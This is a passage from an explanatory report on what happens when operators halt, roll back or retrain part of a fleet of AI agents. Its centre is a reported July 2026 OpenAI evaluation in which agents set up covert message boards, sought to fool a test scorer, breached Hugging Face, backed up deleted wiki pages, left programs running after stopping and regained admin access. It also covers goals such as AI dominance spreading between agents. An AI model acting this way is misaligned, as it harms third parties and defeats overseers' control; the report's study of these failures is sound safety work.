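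After a deliberate halt, starting more instances relieves the ones still running, but the new copies may repeat the behavior that led to the halt. Software that keeps the number of instances constant might even replace the stopped ones automatically. Draining the agents first and stopping them in small groups reduces the sudden load on the remaining instances.

### Token quotas that all the agents share

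Servers usually run out of processor time or memory, but language-model agents can also reach a limit on how much they may use the model. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for a whole organization, measured in requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A program that exceeds any of them gets an error instead of an answer. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* describes limits for organizations and projects rather than individual users.

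Halting agents at first frees part of the organization's token quota. Suppose the quota is 2 million input tokens a minute and ten coding agents use 180,000 each, or 1.8 million in total. Stopping two lowers usage to 1.44 million. When the other eight take over the work, usage returns to 1.8 million, and they also have to read the code and notes that the stopped agents already had in their contexts. If two of them each read an extra 150,000 tokens in the same minute, the fleet exceeds its quota. Any of the eight can then get errors, including those that took on no extra work.

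A fleet can also exceed a rate limit even when its average use is below it. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second, so a short burst can cause errors. It also separately limits sharp increases in usage, and a group of paused agents might trigger those limits by resuming together.

Operators can give different groups of agents their own quotas. An example in Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* allows one workspace 500,000 of the organization's 10 million input tokens a minute. This stops a struggling group from using up the other groups' share, but its remaining agents may then reach their own limit while most of the organization's quota is unused. In the same example, several versions of Claude Opus share one limit, so moving agents between those versions wouldn't give them more quota.

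### Less time to think

Delays can also lower the quality of an agent's work. Suppose an agent has ten minutes for a task and makes 100 calls, one after another, to the request-serving fleet described earlier. At 3 seconds each, the calls take five minutes. If a halt raises the response time to 5.4 seconds, they take nine minutes, which leaves one minute instead of five for everything else. The agent may stop before running tests that it would have run without the halt.

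An operator might save tokens by lowering the maximum length of each answer. OpenAI counts a model's reasoning toward that maximum, so a lower cap can cut the reasoning short or leave no room for the answer. Other operators set up their software to send requests to a smaller fallback model when the usual one is unavailable. Google recommends the same approach for search engines, which can search only part of their data when overloaded. But if an agent is switched to a fallback in the middle of a long task, a different model continues from the same context, possibly without anyone noticing.

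These effects follow from how limits and fallbacks work, but their size in real fleets is unknown. None of the studies that removed agents from language-model teams measured how much of the lost performance came from overload.

### Waiting for a person

Many agents need a person's approval for risky actions, and they also share the reviewers who give it. Suppose reviewers can handle 60 requests an hour and ten agents send 5 each. If we treat the reviewers as a single queue, the average wait for a decision is 1/(60 − 50) of an hour, or 6 minutes. Stopping two agents cuts it to 3 minutes if the others carry on as before. But an operator who has just stopped two agents for misbehaving may require approval for more of what the other eight do. If each now sends 10 requests an hour, reviewers who can handle 60 receive 80, and the backlog grows for as long as those rates hold.

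A power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 overloaded the remote workers who assist Waymo's robotaxis. The outage was not a deliberate halt, and it added load by increasing requests for help rather than by removing cars from the fleet. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

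Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that the first traffic signals failed around noon without notable problems for its cars. Requests didn't rise far above normal until about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other reasons, so it doesn't measure the backlog alone.

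The delays also affected people outside the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a city hearing, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow remote assistance, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

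Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works if few cars need help at once, but a blackout makes many cars send the same request simultaneously. The assistants' usual spare capacity isn't public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff step in.

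Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. An operator halting part of an agent fleet could likewise answer a predictable question once for all the remaining agents.

### Overload that looks like a change in behavior

From the street, the waiting cars could easily have seemed to have forgotten how to handle a dark traffic light. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". After a partial halt, an operator could make the same mistake about the surviving agents:

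| What the operator sees | How extra load could cause it | What it may look like |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning and skipped tests | the agent reaches its time or token limit earlier | carelessness, or a lesson learned from the halt |
| A different style and new kinds of mistakes | a fallback model is answering | a change in the agent's goals or abilities |
| No replies to messages | the queue is long or the quota is used up | refusal to cooperate |
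| The same action carried out twice | the software retried after a timeout, although the first attempt had worked | an attempt to get around a block |
| Long pauses before risky steps | the reviewers have a backlog | new caution since the halt |

Overload can also change what an agent decides to do. When a quota error enters its context, the agent may look for another way to finish its task, perhaps by using a key that belongs to a stopped agent. The operator can then add capacity, but that won't undo what the agent has already done.

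Restarting the stopped agents may not reveal why the others changed their behavior. If the others quickly return to normal, load is a likely explanation. If they don't, they may have learned something from the halt, but the fleet may also be in a metastable overload, which persists after its trigger is gone. The operator needs to check the queues and error rates before attributing the change to learning.

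## Messages and memory that outlast a stopped agent

Extra capacity can relieve overloaded agents, but it doesn't remove the messages and memory that stopped agents left in shared state. Other agents, sometimes ones started later, can use these to continue a stopped agent's work long after it has stopped.

### How work continues without its author

Suppose instance 3 of the ten coding agents asks instance 5 to delete the old login code on Friday, when the new version should be ready. Instance 3 also schedules a nightly job that moves user accounts to the new format. The operator then stops instance 3. The job still runs every night because it doesn't need an agent. On Friday, instance 5 deletes the old login code, although nobody has finished the new version. Both steps made sense only if instance 3 was going to finish its own part.

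Deleting instance 3's messages on Thursday wouldn't help, because instance 5 has already read the request and has it in its context. Each kind of leftover takes effect at a different time and needs a different response:

| What the stopped agent left | When it takes effect | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A note or message | when another agent reads it | delete or correct it before then |
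| A request that another agent has accepted | when that agent acts on it | tell the agent to drop it |
| A task in the queue | when a free agent claims it | cancel it |
| A scheduled job or background program | at its set time, with no agent involved | stop the job itself |
| A shared password or key | whenever someone with a copy uses it | revoke it |

Agents can also pass requests on to each other. If instance 5 has already asked instance 6 to do the deletion, telling instance 5 to drop the request may come too late.

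### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of agents continuing one another's work occurred during OpenAI's internal evaluation of its models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

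OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software packages through the same service, Artifactory, and some found they could leave messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

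Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to make the test's automatic scorer accept a false solution. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They broke into its production systems and copied private data and source code. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models or datasets.

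| Date (2026, UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts the first message on the package service, asking for a missing file |
| July 4–6 | Agent traffic takes the service down; OpenAI pauses evaluations and replaces the service with an empty copy |
| July 7–8 | Evaluations restart, and new agents set up new message boards |
| July 9 | The founder of the main board gives its notes to a new agent |
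| July 9–11 | Several waves of resets return agents to earlier states |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Many agents stop at the same time, around 01:30 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects an intrusion into its own systems, stops the evaluations and discovers its link to the attack |

Four of these events work as natural experiments, because something removed agents or their memories while other agents or their messages remained. Nobody planned them as tests, so they have no control groups. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI's report agrees with theirs on the main sequence of events, but the two aren't fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the data and used some of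 Wijk and colleagues' findings.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same test, so an ordinary fleet might behave quite differently after a halt.

### New agents after the wipe

By early July, agents had used the package service as a message board for almost two months. Nextgov reports that some agents assigned work to one another or left scripts so another model could continue where they stopped. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the service.

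OpenAI then paused several evaluations, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw that had given them administrator rights. On July 6 it switched to a newly installed copy of the service, which erased the messages on the old board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7.

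By 17:00 UTC on July 8, about 20 hours after the first agents in the investigators' data started, some agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. At about 23:00, another agent posted the first message on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, not counting files.

The main board's founder belonged to the new runs, although news reports describe the agents as having recreated the board or brought it back, which makes it sound as if the same agents had returned. The founder also didn't know about the other board, which had started about five hours earlier that day. The founder's transcript shows that, before starting the board, it noticed that it could write to the service, concluded hours later that its task was impossible, and realized that other agents using the service might be able to help.

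Agents had therefore started two boards within hours, and the second founder hadn't copied the first. This suggests a disposition the copies shared rather than a message that survived the wipe. The old board may still have had some influence, because the model's weights could have preserved some of that experience. OpenAI notes that the research model was in training while the old board existed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that training to June 11 and says the model could use messages left by earlier models.

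OpenAI also found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became much more common.

The new boards could therefore reflect a general tendency to look for other agents, or a specific habit of looking for them on this service. An operator who replaced the service might end the specific habit but not the general tendency. To distinguish the two, OpenAI could test a similar model trained without access to the old board, or give the July model a service it had never used. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which gives the general explanation some support.

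The new runs also had the conditions that had encouraged the first board: impossible tasks, a shared service and, for some agents, enough budget to run for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and they could reason for longer. Its timeline mentions a June message on a second copy of the service but no wipe of that copy, so some old messages may have survived.

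The measures of July 5 and 6 set the agents back. They had gained administrator rights over the service on June 26, and after the rebuild they didn't regain them until July 13, when they used a different flaw. The security fixes probably explain most of this delay, but the new agents also had to rediscover things they could have read on the old board. OpenAI had aimed its repairs at the break-in rather than the messages. The leaders responsible for its incident response didn't yet understand that the agents' communication was important.

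Deleting messages while the agents that wrote them are still running can instead prompt those agents to save copies elsewhere. In spring 2026, other OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the timeline. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on June 2, but two weeks later the agents began a week of about 13,000 edits. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, so they made backup copies and posted where to find them. The edits stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but another burst followed on July 1 and 2.

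The agents on the wiki saw the deletions and worked around them. The July 8 agents had no deletions to react to because OpenAI had cleared the board before they started. Clearing shared state between runs avoids that reaction, but it doesn't stop the next agents from starting again.

### An agent that passed on its notes

About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent contacted the founder. It had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work longer, and it asked for the founder's full notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file with its findings and unfinished projects.

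The founder was still running that afternoon and was passing on its work before its budget ran out. The handover therefore shows what an agent may do when it expects to stop soon, rather than how a group responds to a sudden halt.

The notes saved the successor some work, such as examining a piece of source code that the founder had already examined. But the founder also mistakenly told the successor that the scorer would reject solutions obtained in an unintended way. The agents had inferred this from a paper about the test, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used such a check. The successor went on to organize hundreds of agents, largely to get around the supposed check. The successor might have made the same mistake if it had read the paper itself.

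While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Stopping the founder after the handover would have left the successor and its assignments in place. Even if OpenAI had also stopped the successor, the agents that had received this work, directly or through others, would still have had their assignments.

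The successor also revived a project whose first contributors had stopped. On the morning of July 9, several agents near the end of their budgets had tried to find out how scoring worked by leaving small background programs that would message the board during scoring, when the agents were no longer running. A few of these programs worked, and then the project ended. The successor later read the reports and assigned the project to new agents, which recruited others with little budget left. On July 11, one of these experiments provided new information about the scorer.

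In DRAMA, the household system described earlier, a scheduler decides which agent takes over a missing agent's task. Here there was no rule for who should take over, and agents often reasoned that they wanted to help their peers. They also seemed to understand one another's very short messages surprisingly easily, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. A handover between two very different models might not work as well.

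The effect of the notes is hard to determine because no comparable agent took over the same task without them, and the board already contained many of the same findings. The successor's large budget might have made it an important coordinator even without the notes.

Agents also took over work that nobody had assigned to them. One team relied on a shared file that only one member, B, was allowed to change. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, another member, D, considered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D and left the file unchanged.

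D would probably have done the same if an operator had stopped B to get rid of the file, because D's only evidence was B's silence. Elsewhere on the board, two agents agreed in advance to restore each other's files, apparently so that the files would survive if either agent crashed or exited.

### Resets that left the messages in place

Each agent worked in its own container. From July 9, some containers crashed and restarted from an earlier state. The restart also returned the agent's memory to that state and removed the most recent part of its transcript, but its messages on the board remained. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

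A reset agent could therefore use the board to recover some of what it had lost, including the group's conventions. Agents began to save copies of their notes there for this purpose. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

The agents also learned from what happened to others. After the first report of a reset, one agent volunteered to try to cause one and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, other agents became worried, concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test. After that, the group was much more careful about forcing resets.

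That evening, an agent told the others to end a different experiment because the volunteers running it had all stopped posting. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped in the previous five minutes, compared with at most four in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. They didn't confirm that the experiment had caused the stops.

OpenAI was evaluating these agents rather than training them, so the warnings could affect them only through what they read. Nobody announced that an agent had stopped. The others inferred it from missing messages and changed their plans. An operator who halts an agent without explanation could cause a similar reaction, and the remaining agents may guess the wrong reason.

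Some of their guesses about resets were wrong. They first blamed a lack of memory in the containers, until agents with plenty of free memory also reported resets. One agent thought the resets came at regular intervals and persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next wave, which didn't arrive when predicted. Agents that expect a halt might also rush their work, but this one case is weak evidence for that.

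After two larger waves around midnight on July 10, one agent built a monitor, a background program in its container that sent regular signals to the board. A gap in the signals would show when a reset had happened. The signals stopped early on July 12, and the investigators' impression is that the monitor worked as planned.

Many of the agents wanted resets to happen. Some hoped that a reset would erase evidence of cheating from their transcripts or give them an easier target. This monitoring is therefore poor evidence that the agents were trying to avoid being stopped. It is also poor evidence of peer-preservation, which other experiments test directly. The agents' own tampering may have caused some of the resets, though the evidence for this is weak. OpenAI withheld the number of resets and the details of how they worked.

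### The loss of the coordinators

By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages on the board were about the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents had become coordinators, dividing the attack into parts and assigning them to other agents. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. The eleven agents that an AI classifier identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning.

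The remaining agents still had the board, the stolen credentials and the access the group had already gained, but activity related to Hugging Face fell sharply. Traffic on the board had already dropped substantially by the time the company locked the agents out on July 13.

Many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, so this does not by itself show that a partial halt aimed at coordinators can end a group's project. If 500 agents each send ten messages an hour and 300 of them stop, the total falls from 5,000 messages an hour to 2,000 without any change in how the other 200 behave. Losing the coordinators would have had an additional effect only if the remaining agents also became less active or changed what they worked on.

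Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline both to the loss of agents and to the attack's failure to produce anything useful for fooling the scorer. The founder's successor, for example, had hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face and the test, but seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned to look for one found nothing.

The investigators also don't know why so many agents stopped. They think an external process probably killed them, because agents from two batches with different start times stopped together and none had mentioned a shared budget limit. But the investigators didn't check the ends of those transcripts, and some transcripts were incomplete. The mass stop isn't in OpenAI's list of key events. If its cause also disrupted the agents that kept running, that disruption may explain some of the decline.

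The attack continued after the coordinators stopped. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials on July 12 and downloaded a large private file. Late that evening they entered the company's internal network, and early on July 13 they copied source code. Some of the most serious steps came when the board had far fewer messages, so an operator watching only the message count could have thought the danger was passing.

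Another agent had become an important coordinator by July 13. It mainly directed a new attack on OpenAI's package service and, the investigators believe with less confidence, what remained of the attack on Hugging Face. The incident is therefore weak evidence that losing coordinators slows a group down, and stronger evidence that a group with working credentials and tools can continue without them.

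Hugging Face's lockout affected every agent that relied on its systems, whatever its role. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait, one because it thought the service was overloaded. Another posted on the board that a credential was no longer valid. These examples don't show whether the agents would have found another way in, because the investigation covered events only up to July 13.

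### Leftovers that another model used

Six days later, on July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found keys and code from the attack that earlier agents had left on the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents ran another internal model in the same family as OpenAI's Astra, but with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

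After the July 6 wipe, new agents built new boards without the old messages. On July 19, a different model continued the earlier agents' work because their material was still available. Clearing the service after July 13 might have prevented this break-in, but OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had attacked anyone.

An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 UTC, but stopping them didn't remove what the agents had created. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI staff shut down six running programs that the agents had set up, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also blocked the package service and later removed it from the environment where the agents ran.

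Finding every running copy took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found one more version still running with little traffic and shut it down.

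## Rolling back or retraining some copies while others stay unchanged

An operator who distrusts an agent's behavior but still needs its work can roll the agent back or retrain it, then return it to its tasks. If the operator does this to only some copies, two versions work side by side. The changed agents may misunderstand the unchanged ones, learn the unwanted behavior from them again, or absorb it from training data the unchanged agents produced. Changing the whole fleet at once prevents only some of these problems.

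### Private conventions

A convention is a practice that works because everyone involved follows it. For example, the ten coding agents might write "done" in the notes file when a task's code is finished but untested, and whichever agent sees the note runs the tests. The operator then rolls instances 3 and 7 back to a version that writes "done" only after testing. Either version would have worked well in a fleet of its own, but now when instance 5 marks a task as done, instance 3 takes this to mean the code has been tested and releases it untested.

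*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines compatibility by results: two agents are compatible if they achieve a high return together. A cross-play matrix records the result for every pair, with entries

Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where J is the expected total reward when agent i's policy πᵢ works with agent j's policy πⱼ. If the old and new coding agents each finish 90% of tasks with copies of themselves but mixed pairs finish only 60%, testing each version separately won't reveal the problem.

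*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how training creates such pairs. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever and always score 1, while agents from separate training runs match only by luck and score 0.1 on average. If matching on one of the levers scores only 0.9, that lever is the best choice with an unfamiliar partner because only it stands out. Agents that train together never choose it, since they can score more with any other lever.

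The researchers found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints, such as which of the partner's cards are blue. Agents that train together therefore give hints extra meanings. One agent hinted at a particular color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took that hint as a request to play the second card.

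Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and compared their average scores:

| Training method | With the training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play shuffles the color names separately for each player during training, so a hint's meaning can't depend on a particular color. The extra task is to predict whether a card is playable or can be discarded. All four kinds of agent scored about 24 with their training partners, so those scores didn't indicate how well they would play with partners they hadn't trained with.

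The 12 agents in each group differed in network design as well as random starting point. A previously released agent did much better, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random starting point. However, Hu and colleagues had picked it for its cross-play scores. The number of versions also matters. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that three different agents had more trouble than two copies of one agent with one copy of another. A single partial rollback creates only two versions, but repeated ones could create many.

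In 2026, researchers were still studying how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether pairing agents that differ only in their random starting points is enough, or whether differences in implementation also matter. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write programs that play Hanabi and another cooperative game, Yokai. The main measure of success is how well each program plays with independently written ones, but while the agents work, they can test a program only with a copy of itself. Their instructions warn that the program with the highest score in these tests isn't necessarily the best one for unfamiliar partners, and tell them to avoid private conventions that succeed only if both players use the same strategy.

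The Hanabi scores probably overstate the danger for a rolled-back language-model agent. It shares its history with the unchanged copies up to the rollback, whereas the Hanabi agents trained separately from the start. The rolled-back agent can also ask what "done" means. But it has no reason to ask when it already has a plausible interpretation, so both versions should have the fleet's conventions in writing.

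Switching the whole fleet to one version at once would remove this mismatch between agents, but the new version could still misread notes that the old one left.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Ordinary software can fail in the same way. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a mismatch between eight servers cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012.

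The servers divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, but didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The flag activated the new function on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

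When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending new orders to the exchanges because the check that should have stopped Power Peg no longer worked. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and no one acted on them.

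In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to all eight servers. If the servers shared orders equally, the proportion of flagged orders that reached the faulty function rose from one eighth to 100%.

Installing the new code on all eight servers at once would have prevented the loss. But returning all eight to the old code made the problem worse, even though the servers now matched. The rollback would have been safe only if Knight had also removed the flag from incoming orders or stopped accepting them. Similarly, an operator who rolls back a fleet of agents has to check whether the restored version can correctly handle the messages, tasks and files it will receive.

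The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have caught the missed server. It also criticized Knight for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

### Learning the old behavior again

A restored agent may avoid a mismatch by adapting to the others. This is a problem if the operator restored it to remove a habit that the others still have.

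*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how language-model agents develop shared habits. Its experiment uses the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five rounds, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger population, and nothing rewards agreement across the group.

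In the main experiment, groups of 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. Every group eventually settled on a single letter, and all but those using the least advanced model did so by round 15. Results from Llama 3.1 70B with only two letters, Q and M, help explain why. After one round in which an agent's letter matched its partner's, the agent repeated that letter 99.4% of the time. After one mismatch, it switched to the letter its partner had used 97.3% of the time.

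The copies also had a collective preference that individual agents didn't show. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose Q and M about equally often, yet all 40 groups settled on M. By the third round, agents reacted differently to equivalent histories: an agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

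To test how stable a convention was, the researchers started with a population in full agreement and added a committed minority, agents that always chose the other letter. The number needed to convert everyone else varied greatly:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the strong convention | Needed to overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
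| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents. The models aren't perfectly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds and the researchers ran that test three times instead of ten.

The threshold also depends on which two conventions compete. In one population studied in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed group of 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Thresholds were stable in large populations but could vary substantially from run to run in small ones. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold changes with how many contacts the committed agents have.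 They simulated 10,000 agents using response patterns taken from four language models. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median threshold was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest.

None of these experiments rolled agents back, so applying their results to a rollback is an inference. Suppose the operator restores two of ten agents and the other eight keep the existing convention. If partners meet at random, a restored agent's first partner will follow the existing convention eight times out of nine. A restored agent with little memory will probably switch after the first mismatch. One whose restored memory is full of successful rounds with a different convention may take longer to switch, but most of its new partners will still push it toward the existing one.

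The two restored agents would act as a committed minority only if something, such as a firm instruction, stopped them from adapting. They would make up 20% of the fleet, which is slightly below the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than half the share needed to overturn Llama 3.1's strong convention, and above both thresholds for Llama 3. The same rollback might therefore have no lasting effect in one fleet and change all ten agents in another. With only ten agents, even repeating the same rollback could produce different results.

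The letters in the naming game are also arbitrary, whereas skipping tests saves time whether or not other agents do it. Two agents that insist on testing might therefore need more support than we would expect from the game, or less if the shared instructions already require testing.

Restoring all ten agents at once would leave no unchanged agents from which they could relearn the habit, but it wouldn't remove a preference built into the model. Every Llama 3.1 group settled on M from a fresh start, and groups that started in agreement on Q moved to M on their own. A fleet with such a preference could return to its old convention after a complete reset, much as new agents rebuilt message boards after OpenAI had wiped the old ones. To prevent this, the operator would need to change the model or its instructions as well as reset the agents' memory.

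### Goals that spread through messages and files

Agents can also pass on goals that directly conflict with their assigned work. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a team of six coding agents that took tasks from a shared queue, much like the ten-agent fleet. One agent had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as affected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

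An ideology of AI dominance over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Benign ideas, such as a passion for whale welfare, generally spread more easily. Adoption was low when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea to the rest.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each session. They still passed some ideas through chains of up to ten meetings by writing them into files that they read at the start of the next session. The content often changed along the way. One message about the rights of AI systems became a vaguer practice of treating other agents as real, but the instruction to pass it on remained.

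Restoring an agent's earlier context is not enough to remove an idea that is still in its files. Turning off its memory tool may not be enough either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that left misaligned goals for later agents, including ones running a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

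Even a fully restored agent can acquire the goal again from agents that still have it. Suppose, for illustration, that each meeting with an affected agent has a 20% chance of passing the goal on. If a restored agent meets eight affected agents once each, and the meetings are independent, its chance of avoiding the goal is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test restored agents, which might be more or less susceptible than the new ones in their experiments.

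They found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them. An operator could add this warning to the restored agents' instructions, but it might not stop an ordinary bad habit from spreading. Advice to skip an unreliable test, for example, looks more like a useful tip from a colleague than an ideology.

Restoring every agent and all the shared files at the same time would remove both sources of the goal. If only the agents were restored, the whole fleet could pick up the goal again from the files at the start of its next session.

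### Training data from the unchanged copies

Retraining a copy requires new training data, while rolling it back to earlier weights does not. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and the records of copies still in service are a convenient source. If those copies still have the unwanted trait, the retrained copies may acquire it from their text, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait.

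Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered its answers to leave only properly formatted numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. They trained a control student on numbers from a model that had not been told it loved an animal.

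With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, students trained on numbers generated by a teacher generally became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal. The effect could be much larger for politicians, with one politician's name appearing in 0.06% of the control student's answers and 78% of the trained student's. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

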